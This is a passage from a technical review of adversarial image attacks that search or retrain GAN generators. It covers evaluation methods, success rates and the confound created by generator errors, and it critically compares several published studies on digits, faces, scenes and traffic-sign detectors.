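Realistic images fill only a thin, curved region, called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel values. Zhao and colleagues describe their adversarial images as lying on this manifold. If they do, each one could have appeared in a test set, and the classifier's mistake on it is an ordinary test error that the search found.

Stutz and colleagues tested part of this by measuring how far adversarial images lie from the manifold. They used their letters in a thousand fonts, which a known process had shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For letters altered by small pixel perturbations, they looked for the nearest image the process could have made. It was almost always the unaltered original, so the perturbation had moved the image nearly straight off the manifold. Their explanation is that a well-trained classifier's loss is close to zero all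 along the manifold, so it rises fastest in directions away from it. They got the same result for handwritten characters with a cruder approximation of the manifold.

They then searched only among images on the manifold. They still found errors, although these were much harder to find than pixel perturbations. On the letters in known fonts, these errors can't be the generator's, because the process fixes which letter each image shows. (It doesn't quite fix what people would read, since an H turned on its side looks like an I.)

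Stutz and colleagues also trained classifiers on the errors they found, which helps to distinguish the explanations. Training on ordinary test errors should raise accuracy on new images much more than training on a generator's peculiar flaws. The gain was large for the letters in known fonts, especially with few training images. It was still significant for handwritten characters but nearly disappeared for pictures of clothing, which their generative model imitated less well. It also shrank for photographs of faces, where most of the adversarial images did not look realistic. The "ordinary test error" explanation therefore seems right where the generator is good and weaker where it is worse.

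#### Why there are errors near almost every image

A classifier can be 99% accurate and still have an error close to almost every image. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using an artificial task in which they knew the data manifold exactly. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A network had to predict which sphere each point was on.

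They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used gradients to search for errors, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

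They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a small cap of errors around a pole has to reach nearly to the equator and ends up close to almost every point. The networks they trained, with three different designs and five amounts of training data, all came close to this limit. On this task, the only way to push errors much further away is to make fewer of them.

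Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the limit carries over directly to real images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies an average pixel distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as the network's were, and a better network could have them further away.

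The geometry of a GAN's latent space, however, is much more like that of the spheres. The codes follow a normal distribution by design, and a similar theorem holds for them. If the classifier and generator disagree on a share μ of random codes, the average distance from a random code to the nearest disagreement is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), however many numbers the code has. For a disagreement rate of 1%, this bound is 2.3, a fifth of the length of a typical code of 128 numbers. So even if the linear argument fails, most starting codes have a disagreement nearby for a search to find, as long as random codes sometimes produce disagreements.

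This limit applies to the generator's mistakes as well as the classifier's. A generator that draws the wrong class from 1% of random codes has such a mistake within about 2.3 of a typical code. Cutting that rate to 0.1% raises the distance only to about 3.1. Even a good generator's images therefore need a label check, and the geometry alone doesn't determine which network's mistakes the search will reach first.

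#### Later tests

Several later papers examined whether these errors are inevitable and whether they lie on the manifold.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect classifier for the two spheres that uses the distances between data points and holds up even under attack. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so with a suitable distance threshold, every point on the inner sphere has many neighbours and every point on the outer sphere has none. Moving a point slightly doesn't change this. This is compatible with the limit because the classifier makes almost no errors, but it means the vulnerability came from the networks and their training rather than from the task.

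*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports an experiment with 66 million training images from a process that the researchers controlled. Most of the remaining test errors were close to the true boundary between classes, where images are hard to label. Pixel attacks still worked well, but restricting the search to the manifold made them over 90% less effective. More data can therefore remove most of the errors that a search on the manifold would find, as we would expect if they are ordinary test errors.

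*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) seems to conflict with Stutz and colleagues' finding that errors on the manifold are harder to obtain. It reports that attacks that change the code of a GAN or a similar generative model succeeded more often than attacks that leave the manifold. One possible reason is that a generative model only approximates the manifold. Some successful images may lie slightly off it or show the wrong class, and either would raise the success rate.

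The boundary between on and off the manifold also depends on the definition. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) distinguishes the two by how much each feature varies in the data, rather than by how useful it is for classification.

### Do generated images differ from real ones?

In their conclusion, Song and colleagues offer another explanation, covariate shift, where the images a classifier is used on follow a different distribution from its training images. Ordinary training does not guarantee accuracy on such images, and Song and colleagues think that both pixel attacks and their own attack exploit this.

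The shift could come from the search, which picks codes that random sampling would rarely produce. It could also come from the generator, whose images may have slightly blurred edges or odd textures that no real photograph has. If the generator is the cause, the classifier is still wrong, because people can read the digit, but its mistake is weak evidence of how it handles real images.

It would help to separate these possibilities if someone generated images from random codes, without any search, and measured how often the classifier and people each give the requested class. Song and colleagues report neither figure. Zhao and colleagues' image experiments don't include the classifier's accuracy on images rebuilt by the inverter. The closest test in the attack literature is the filtering test in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, where the generator had caused about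 a third of the disagreements, but that test covers only images on which the networks already disagree.

Song and colleagues' transfer results give some indirect evidence about whether the generator's flaws cause the errors. The three classifiers without certified defences correctly labelled 93% to 95% of the images that had fooled Madry's network. They would have done much worse if the flaws confused every classifier trained on real digits, so the flaws can account for errors on at most about 5% to 7% of the images for these three. The two certified networks did considerably worse, so they may be more sensitive to the generator's style.

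Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) ran the control more directly, though for other reasons, in *How good is my GAN?* They trained a classifier on real images and measured its accuracy on generated ones, a score they call GAN-test. The score should be close to the classifier's accuracy on new real images. A much lower score means that the generated images are poor, and a much higher one suggests that the GAN has memorised its training images. One of the GANs they evaluated, a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty and an auxiliary classifier, has nearly the same design as Song and colleagues'. They found that the quality of GAN images fell significantly as the datasets became more complex, so covariate shift is a bigger worry for photographs than for digits.

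GAN-test doesn't measure variety, because a generator that perfectly copied one training image would score very well. To measure variety, Shmelkov and colleagues also train a classifier on generated images and test it on real ones. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) similarly compares classifiers trained on GAN samples with classifiers trained on real data. These tests measure how much of the real variety a GAN has lost, but not how often a classifier trained on real images misclassifies generated ones.

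Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, found a much smaller gap with a newer generator, BigGAN. They trained it on the same images as the classifiers, generated labelled samples without search, and used each classifier's accuracy on these samples to predict its accuracy on real test images. The predicted and actual accuracies were close across many network designs on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In a benchmark of 756 classifiers, the predictions accounted for 93% to 99.5% of the variation in test accuracy, depending on the group of classifiers. The result surprised Zhang and colleagues because GANs often fail to reproduce the full variety of their training data.

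If Song and colleagues' generators behaved the same way, covariate shift in the unsearched images would explain few of the errors, and the search would cause most of them. But Zhang and colleagues tested different GANs and did not test networks with defences. Similar overall accuracy can also hide differences that cancel out, since generated images could be easier to classify because they vary less and harder because of their flaws. People did not check the labels either, so an image that doesn't match its label because of a generator mistake counts as a classifier error.

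An attack can also avoid relying on the class the generator was supposed to draw. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) search for two codes that produce nearly identical images but different responses from the classifier. Unless the images lie on a real boundary, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, people would give both the same label, so the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. Against Defense-GAN, which uses a GAN to clean adversarial images before classifying them, the attack cut accuracy to 3%. Both images still come from a generator, though, so they could share flaws that real photographs don't have.

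## What other ways of searching the latent space have been tried?

Zhao and colleagues sample the latent space at random, which requires only the classifier's predicted labels but many queries. Song and colleagues use a gradient search, which is much more efficient but requires the classifier's parameters. Later researchers tried to make the search more efficient at one of these levels of access, or used an intermediate level, such as access to the classifier's confidence scores.

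The smallest change to the search is to start from a real image and follow gradients. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* does this on 128×128-pixel photographs and reports perceptually smaller changes than with random sampling.

### Retraining the generator

Wang and colleagues use white-box access to change the generator instead of the code. After training, their AT-GAN turns a random code into an adversarial image without search.

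In the first of two training stages, they train an AC-GAN with a Wasserstein critic and gradient penalty, much like the generator in the gradient search. However, they train the auxiliary classifier on generated images as well as real ones, using the requested class as the correct label for each generated image. If the generator produces a 1 when given the class 7, this training pushes the auxiliary classifier to label that 1 a 7, which makes it less accurate at classifying the generator's images.

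In the second stage, they copy the finished generator, freeze the original, and train the copy to minimise

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[H\left(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)),\, y_t\right)\right] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\|G_{\text{original}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\|_2\right]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy H, which is small when the attacked classifier f is confident in the target class y_t. The second is the pixel distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same code and class, plus a little random noise ρ. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1 and trained for 100 epochs. If β were very large, the copy could barely change the original images, and they note that the objective would then resemble an ordinary perturbation attack.

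The second term, pixel distance, is meant to keep the images realistic. Wang and colleagues object that the gradient search's auxiliary classifier cannot ensure this. But pixel distance doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its class either, since changing a few pixels can turn a 4 into a 9. If the classifier under attack is very accurate, the most obvious way to get the target label is to generate an image of the target class, and only the distance term discourages this.

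#### Success rates

Wang and colleagues attacked MNIST digits, the female and male faces of CelebA, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. For each dataset, they trained several network designs in four ways, once normally and three times with different kinds of adversarial training. The table averages their published success rates over all the networks for each dataset.

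| Dataset | Networks | Projected gradient descent on pixels | Gradient search for codes | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 75.8% | 70.6% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 72.7% | 84.0% | 94.8% |
| CelebA | 12 | 35.3% | 90.6% | 97.7% |

AT-GAN did best on average on each dataset, though the gradient search beat it on several of the Fashion-MNIST networks. The gap is widest where adversarial training worked as intended. On one MNIST network trained against projected gradient descent, that attack succeeded 5.9% of the time and AT-GAN succeeded 91.4% of the time.

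These percentages measure something different from Song and colleagues' 84% to 92%. Guo, Qian and colleagues' (2025) survey of attacks, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, defines the attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong. For generated images, that definition also counts every image in which the generator drew the wrong thing. The February 2020 version of the AT-GAN paper reports no human labelling, so it is unknown how many of the 97.3% are real classifier errors.

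The baseline is also a weaker version of the gradient search. A search that restarts until it succeeds would score 100% on this measure, so Wang and colleagues apparently gave the baseline only one attempt per image. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they ran it for 200 steps with the auxiliary weight set to 0, so their objection to the auxiliary classifier applies only to the CelebA runs.

Some indirect evidence suggests that AT-GAN's images keep their class. Wang and colleagues plotted 5,000 real test images and 5,000 adversarial ones using t-SNE, a method that places similar images close together. The classes stayed in separate clusters with AT-GAN but mixed with the other attacks. If many of the requested 7s had really been 1s, they should have landed among the 1s. However, this is a judgment by eye, and Wang and colleagues marked a few of AT-GAN's samples as unrealistic.

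#### A theorem that proves too much

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that AT-GAN's images are as realistic and varied as real data. They argue that if the copied generator's images stay within a small distance of the original's, the two distributions become the same as that distance shrinks. A perfectly trained original reproduces the real data, so the copy does too.

AT-GAN's own results rule out the claim that its digits follow the same distribution as real ones. One ordinary MNIST network mislabels 0.9% of real test digits, so it would mislabel about 0.9% of AT-GAN's digits if the distributions matched, but it mislabelled 98.7%. The proof of the claim wrongly treats a small distance between two images as a small difference between two probability densities. Two sets of images can lie very close together and still have no image in common.

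The weaker claim, that each image could pass for a real one, may still be true. In that case, AT-GAN would produce almost only the rare digits that this classifier gets wrong.

#### Speed and transfer

Once trained, AT-GAN made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, at least 750 times faster than the gradient search. It was slightly faster than even the single-step fast gradient sign method, because it no longer needs the classifier.

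The 0.2 seconds do not include the second training stage, which the attacker has to repeat for every new classifier. For a thousand test images, the gradient search would probably finish sooner, since it takes a few minutes. AT-GAN is worthwhile for generating very many images against one fixed classifier. Wang and colleagues mention adversarial training as a use, but the classifier keeps changing during adversarial training, so the generator would have to keep training too.

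AT-GAN's images transferred moderately well to other networks. Of the MNIST images made against one normally trained network, 65.3% also fooled a network with a different design, compared with 23.8% for the gradient search. Against adversarially trained versions of that second network, the two methods had similar rates, 17% to 28% for AT-GAN and 20% to 21% for the gradient search. On faces, the gradient search's images transferred better to the adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues caution that less realistic images may transfer more easily.

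Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, also use a GAN as the attacker. The GAN perturbs latent features without a preset limit on pixel changes. They tested it on datasets up to CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog photographs.

### Evolving a population of codes

An evolutionary algorithm needs no gradients. It keeps a population of codes and gives each a score, called its fitness. It makes new codes by combining parts of high-scoring ones (crossover) and adding random changes (mutation), and repeats this for many generations. Two groups have applied this to adversarial images, with very different fitness functions.

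#### Searching without the classifier

Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, left the attacked classifier out of the search. Their fitness function is

$$1 - |\mathcal{L}_D(G(z)) - 0.5|$$

where 𝓛_D is the loss of the GAN's own discriminator on the generated image. The idea is to find images on the border between real and fake, and to see afterwards which of them a classifier gets wrong. (With the cross-entropy loss they used, a discriminator that is exactly undecided has a loss of 0.69, so a target of 0.5 is slightly off the border.)

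They used a conditional GAN trained on all 70,000 MNIST images, with latent codes of 128 numbers. Each run evolved 100 codes for 40 generations and took about 12 minutes on a graphics card. An image became a candidate if its discriminator loss was within 0.01 of the target and a separate classifier mislabeled it with more than 50% confidence. That classifier was 99.25% accurate on test digits.

A full set of runs for the ten digits generated 40,000 images, of which 616 (1.5%) on average became candidates. Clare and Correia then tested the candidates on two other networks, one ordinary and one with a defence called defensive distillation. The candidates fooled the ordinary network 82% of the time and the defended one 83%.

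The headline result of 82% is a share of the images that had already fooled one classifier, and it amounts to 1.3% of all the images the search generated. The 82% is also suspiciously high. In Song and colleagues' transfer test, the three uncertified networks mislabelled fewer than one in ten of the images that had fooled another network, whereas a wrong digit or a smudge fools every classifier. Clare and Correia acknowledge that their pool contains noise and digits of the wrong class. They consider these rare because a t-SNE plot showed the candidates inside the clusters of real digits, but they report no count.

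The mutation settings make noise likely. Each mutation changes about 13 of a code's 128 numbers by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3, though the original numbers have a standard deviation of only 1. One mutation lengthens a typical code from about 11 to about 16, well outside the region where the generator trained. For the digit 0, the number of misclassified images rose over the generations, but drifting codes would produce the same rise even if the search found no new weakness in the classifier.

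#### Searching with confidence scores

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses the classifier's confidence scores in the fitness function. The attacker can't see inside the classifier but needs its confidence score for each class.

Each candidate is a generator code, a list of floating-point numbers with starting values drawn from a normal distribution. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws three candidates and takes the fittest. Two-point crossover cuts two parent codes at the same two places and exchanges the middle pieces. Mutation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Parents then compete with their offspring for places in the next generation. After trying several settings, Nesmachnow and Toutouh used populations of 50 codes for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, and ran the search for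 400 generations.

For MNIST, they used a conditional GAN with codes of 100 numbers and attacked a multi-layer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) with over 99% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, they used an energy-based conditional GAN with codes of 80 numbers and attacked a ResNet with 94.4% accuracy. They chose the generators whose images good classifiers recognised most often.

Write k for the requested class, p₁ and p₂ for the classifier's highest and second-highest confidences, and p_k for its confidence in the requested class. The two fitness functions are

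$$f_1 = 1 - p_1 \qquad\qquad f_2 = \left(1 - (p_1 - p_2)\right) + (1 - p_k)$$

The first rewards images that leave the classifier unsure of every label. The second rewards a near-tie between the top two labels and low confidence in the requested label.

| Classifier's answer | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with 98%, 1 with 2% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 7 with 51%, 1 with 49% | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| 1 with 98%, 7 with 2% | 0.02 | 1.02 |
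| 1 with 50%, 2 with 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% for each digit | 0.90 | 1.90 |

Under f₁, a confident mistake scores no better than a confident correct answer. A 7 that the classifier barely recognises scores higher than a confident mistake under both functions. f₂ is highest for an image that the classifier splits between two wrong digits, and an unreadable smudge would score well on both functions. The search therefore tends to find images that the classifier is unsure about, and people may find many of them unclear too.

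#### What counted as an attack

| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wrong label | 359,572 (24%) | 523,273 (35%) |
| CIFAR-10, wrong label | 2,321,268 (58%) | 2,990,348 (75%) |
| MNIST, right label, top two within 0.1 | 56,796 | 33,265 |
| CIFAR-10, right label, top two within 0.1 | 247,634 | 38,153 |

The percentages are shares of all the images the search generated, 1.5 million for MNIST and about 4 million for CIFAR-10. The 35% and 75% count only wrong predictions, although Nesmachnow and Toutouh's definition of an attack also includes ambiguous predictions, where the two most likely classes are too close together. The paper counts ambiguous but correct predictions separately, and its breakdown for the digit 3 lists only wrong labels and adds up to the same total.

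However, the classifier made many of the mistakes with low confidence. With f₁, it mislabeled 305,578 of the images requested as airplanes, but its confidence exceeded 50% for only 83,295 of them. With f₂, its confidence exceeded 50% for about three quarters of the airplane errors and 90% for under a third.

Success also varied widely between digits. If the 1.5 million images were spread evenly among them, f₂ produced wrong labels for about 72% of the requested 3s and about 1% of the requested 9s. Most of the confident errors on 3s were 9s.

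Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the generated images had high visual quality and that the human eye could classify them correctly, but they don't describe any study, judges or sample to support this. Checking the 1.5 million digits alone would take one person more than 400 hours at one second per image. The paper includes small samples, such as ten 3s that the classifier labeled as 9s with at least 98% confidence, but selected examples can't support a claim about every image. The 35% and 75% are best read as the share of images for which the classifier's label differed from the requested class.

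The paper concludes from its comparison between datasets that classifiers of objects are more vulnerable than classifiers of digits. But a generator that draws a poor cat more often than a poor 4 would give the same result, and so would the CIFAR-10 classifier's lower accuracy on real images.

To test how much the evolutionary search contributed, they compared it with a local search that changes one code at a time, restarts when it gets stuck, and uses the same number of evaluations. The evolutionary search found 28% more mislabelled digits and 36% more mislabelled photographs. (They report 22% and 27% because they divide the difference by the larger count.) The local search still got a wrong label on roughly 27% of the digits and 55% of the photographs. They don't report how often unsearched images from the same generators are mislabelled, which would have been a more useful baseline.

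The number of attacks also overstates how many separate weaknesses the search found. Because parents survive alongside their offspring, hundreds of mislabelled 3s can descend from one successful code and look much alike. Nesmachnow and Toutouh list variety as a requirement but give no measurement of it.

They compare their results with a 25% to 30% success rate on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which they attribute to Clare and Correia. Clare and Correia's 2023 paper contains no such figure and no experiments on either dataset, so the comparison is unsupported.

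### Following the boundary with labels alone

Commercial services often return only the most likely label or the top few. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) introduces Latent-HSJA, a search method for this setting. It adapts HopSkipJumpAttack, an earlier pixel attack that uses only predicted labels, to the latent codes of StyleGAN2, which generates detailed face photographs.

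The search needs two real images. The source image shows the person human viewers should see, say Anna, and the target image shows the person the classifier should predict, say Beth.

1. An encoder, which does the job of an inverter, finds codes for both photographs. The search starts at Beth's code, whose image the classifier already labels "Beth".
2. Query images on the straight line between the two codes, halving the interval each time, to find the point closest to Anna that still gets the label "Beth". This point lies just inside the boundary.
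3. Make many small random changes to the code there and query each resulting image. Comparing the changes that keep the label with those that lose it gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, which makes room to move, and then repeat step 2 to get closer to Anna.
5. Stop when the queries run out.

Unlike random sampling, Latent-HSJA starts on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary and moves towards Anna's image without crossing it, so the classifier's label is "Beth" throughout. Na and colleagues point out that the success rate is therefore always 100%. The attack has to be judged by whether the final face looks like Anna, because if it still looks like Beth, the classifier is right.

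Each code has 18 rows of 512 numbers, and each row controls one layer of the generator. Na and colleagues found that fitting a code to each photograph by gradient descent overfitted and could make the attack fail, so they used a trained encoder. They also kept only photographs whose rebuilt version got the same label as the original, which prevents label changes caused by reconstruction error from counting as successful attacks.

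They trained one classifier to tell 307 celebrities apart and another to tell women from men. For each classifier, they ran both the search and the original pixel attack on 100 photographs and measured how close the results were to the source photographs. The table gives the results for the celebrity classifier. Face similarity comes from a face-recognition network, and higher is better. Perceptual distance compares the images' features in a neural network, and lower is better.

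| Queries | Face similarity, pixels | Face similarity, codes | Perceptual distance, pixels | Perceptual distance, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search clearly beats the pixel attack when queries are few but falls behind when there are many. For women and men, the pixel attack also overtakes it on face similarity by 10,000 queries, and the two end level on perceptual distance. This makes sense because a pixel attack can keep approaching the source photograph until only faint noise remains. In the latent space, the nearest face with the wrong label may be visibly different from the source, and more queries can't bring it closer.

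The comparison gives the latent search one advantage. Na and colleagues compared the pixel attack's images with the original photograph, but the latent search's images with the encoder's reconstruction of it. Anything the encoder lost does not count against the latent search.

They ran no study with people, so we don't know whether viewers would identify a face with a similarity of 0.82 as Anna. They also concede that the final image is sometimes unusable even when its code is very close to the source's. A person's identity is also harder to check than a digit, since many viewers wouldn't know either face.

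With permission, Na and colleagues also attacked the celebrity recognition service of Clarifai, an image recognition company. The service recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. They used about 20,000 queries for each of five pairs of photographs. At their quoted price of a tenth of a cent per query, one image costs about $20, compared with about $200 for 200,000 queries of random sampling. The average face similarity was 0.694, lower than against their own classifier, which they take as a sign that the service is more robust. Five pairs are too few to conclude much more.

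The attacker also needs a starting image that the classifier already labels as the target person. Na and colleagues showed that randomly generated faces can supply one. They used a StyleGAN trained on other people's photographs, and with 1,000 queries the classifier gave its faces the names of 183 of the 307 celebrities. With 80,000 queries, the number rose to 305. They warn that these faces are not adversarial in themselves, since a face labelled "Beth" may really look like her. The classifier also has no "none of these" option, so it gives every stranger a celebrity's name.

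### Logos that a detector takes for traffic signs

An object detector finds and labels objects anywhere in a scene. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) searched an off-the-shelf GAN that draws company logos for logos that a detector mistakes for traffic signs. They pasted a logo into a picture and followed the detector's gradients back to the latent code, while varying the logo's position, size, brightness and sharpness. They also added a penalty that grows as the mean and variance of the numbers in the code move away from those of a standard normal distribution. Without it, the logos looked visibly worse, so Nesmachnow and Toutouh's search, whose fitness functions have no such penalty, may have the same problem. The search succeeded within 2,000 steps in 67% and 76% of cases against two accurate detectors,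 but in only 5% against a faster and less accurate one. Between 17% and 64% of the logos also fooled another detector, depending on the pair of detectors. The researchers printed nine of the logos on office paper and photographed them from six positions. The detectors reported signs in many of these photographs, often with 99% confidence, but in none of the photographs of two ordinary logos. The researchers didn't run a label check, though it would be easy because people would only have to see that a logo is not a traffic sign.

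### The searches side by side

The query counts for random sampling are estimates based on its published settings and results. The last column shows whether people said what the images depict.

| Search | Access to the classifier | Generator | Data | Cost | Label check by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling around a real image's code (Zhao and colleagues) | Predicted label | Wasserstein GAN and inverter | MNIST, churches and towers | About 200,000 to 800,000 queries per digit | No, only a small study of naturalness |
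| Gradient search from a random code (Song and colleagues) | Parameters | AC-GAN | MNIST, SVHN, CelebA | 100 to 500 gradient steps per attempt | Yes, five workers per image |
| Retrained generator (Wang and colleagues) | Parameters, during training only | AC-GAN and a retrained copy | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA | One training run per classifier, then 0.2 seconds per 1,000 images | No |
| Evolution guided by the discriminator (Clare and Correia) | Label and confidence, after the search only | Conditional GAN | MNIST | 4,000 images and about 12 minutes per run | No formal check |
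| Evolution guided by the classifier (Nesmachnow and Toutouh) | Confidence scores | Conditional GANs | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | About 5,000 images per run on MNIST | Claimed, with no study described |
| Boundary search (Na and colleagues) | Predicted label | StyleGAN2 and encoder | Celebrity faces | Up to 20,000 queries per image | No, only automatic similarity scores |
| Gradient search for false signs (Kotuliak and colleagues) | Parameters | Logo GAN | Traffic-sign detectors | Up to 2,000 gradient steps per logo | No |

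## How far did the generator's quality limit the method on harder pictures?

A latent-space search can return only images that its generator can make. Most of the early experiments used digits, which GANs generate well. Photographs are harder, and those that GANs made in 2017 and 2018 were small, often blurred, and sometimes showed the wrong thing. By 2019, better generators had mostly solved this problem for pictures of one kind of scene at a time. The evidence that they solved it for ImageNet's thousand classes is much weaker.

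### What the search takes over from the generator

The search changes only the latent code, not the generator, so the generator's blur, odd textures and misshapen objects carry over into the results. A generator that lacks variety also hides some of the classifier's errors. For example, if it never produces a 7 with a bar through the stem, the search can't find that the classifier misreads such 7s, and the classifier will look better than it is.

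Moving the latent code makes the images worse, as the adversarial digits made against LeNet showed. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* criticises the gradient search of Song and colleagues because, with an ordinary GAN, even small changes to the code can change the picture a lot and sometimes make it unrealistic.

The generator's own mistakes also compete with the classifier's. Suppose the generator draws the wrong thing for a share q of its codes, and the classifier mislabels a share e of the good images. Someone generates images at random and keeps those that the classifier doesn't give the requested label. If the classifier never gives that label to an image of something else, the share of real classifier errors among the images kept is

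$$\frac{e(1-q)}{e(1-q) + q}$$

Kolter and Wong's certified network mislabels 1.8% of real test digits. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports a filtering test in which 66% of the digits kept were real errors of that network. If the network does about as well on generated digits as on real ones, the formula gives a q of roughly 0.9%. A generator that is wrong less than once in a hundred tries would therefore still cause about a third of the apparent errors.

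If a photograph classifier is wrong 5% of the time and the generator is wrong 10% of the time, only 31% of the classifier's apparent errors are real. If the generator is wrong 1% of the time, the share rises to 83%. A deliberate search does better than random filtering because it targets the classifier's weak points, but it starts from the same error rates.

Harder pictures hurt the method only if the generator's image quality falls faster than the classifier's accuracy. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* treats MNIST as the most challenging dataset for realistic attacks, because the best digit classifiers misclassify only about 0.2% of test images, which leaves few errors for an attack to find.

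### Churches and towers

Zhao and colleagues tried photographs first, using LSUN, a large collection of pictures of scenes and objects. They took all 126,227 pictures in its "Church Outdoor" category and the same number from its "Tower" category, and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. Their generator and critic were deeper than the ones for digits, with four residual blocks each.

The classifier under attack was a multi-layer perceptron with a test accuracy of 71.3%, where guessing between two equally common classes would score 50%. It misclassified about 29 in every 100 real photographs, more than twenty times LeNet's error rate on digits, so anyone could have collected natural errors by looking through the test set. It was a weak classifier even for these pictures. A convolutional network in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* scored 87.7% on all ten of LSUN's scene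 categories, which include churches and towers.

Zhao and colleagues show eight photographs with their altered versions. In the four that turn "church" into "tower", the search sharpened a roof, narrowed buildings, or changed a tree into a tower. In the four that turn "tower" into "church", it narrowed the Eiffel Tower and turned a woman in the picture into a building. They describe the changes as natural for this kind of picture.

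That may be true of how the images look, but it doesn't settle what they show. A church with a sharper roof is still a church, but the picture in which a tree became a tower now contains a tower, so "tower" is a reasonable label and the classifier may have been correct to switch to it. Unless the new building beside it looks like a church, the Eiffel Tower is the most convincing case of a real error, since a narrower tower is still a tower.

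The pilot study asked people only about digits and sentences, and Zhao and colleagues give no latent distances or success rates for the photographs. The eight pairs show that the search runs on colour photographs, but not how often it finds errors there.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge their generator's weakness. They call GAN training brittle and say they had to balance the capacities of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to avoid collapse. They also mention doubts about whether GANs learn the real distribution of images at all. The inverter's accuracy also matters, they note, because a poor code starts the search in the wrong part of the latent space. They respond that others can put a better GAN into the same framework as soon as one appears.

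### Why CIFAR-10 was missing

Song and colleagues left out both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the obvious next step after house numbers. They said the labels in both datasets are harder for workers to judge, a reason unrelated to image quality.

The reason is plausible because the attack's success rate depends on the workers' majority answer being correct. In a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, a cat can look much like a dog, and if most workers chose the wrong label, the attack would count as a failure.

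They also already had a suitable generator design, the CIFAR-10 design by Gulrajani and colleagues, which they had used as the basis for their MNIST and SVHN generators. It fitted SVHN without changes because SVHN pictures have the same size and number of colour channels as CIFAR-10 pictures. For MNIST they had to remove a residual block and cut the output from three channels to one, so training the original design on CIFAR-10 would have been easier than adapting it for MNIST.

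Still, ambiguity and image quality are hard to separate. A worker who can't tell whether a small generated animal is a cat or a dog may be confused by the similarity of the categories or by the generator's blur. Showing which would require workers to label real CIFAR-10 photographs, as they did with real digits. Song and colleagues report no such trial, so the reason they give is an untested expectation.

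One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Song and colleagues' paper objected that the experiments used only small, simple datasets. Because GANs had trouble with bigger and more complex images, the reviewer considered it unknown whether the method would work for tasks such as ImageNet classification. This was a fair doubt in 2018, since a pretrained classifier had found the requested class in about one in ten images from the AC-GANs that Odena and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

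### A GAN trained on ImageNet

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* took up ImageNet in 2019, using published parameters for BigGAN, then the best generator for that dataset. Its researchers did not search the latent codes. They went on training the generator until its images fooled the classifier, here a ResNet-152. For an untargeted attack, the new loss on a generated image x̂ is

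$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = f(\hat{x})_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(\hat{x})_c$$

where y is the requested class and f(x̂)_c is the classifier's score for class c. The loss is negative once some wrong class has the highest score.

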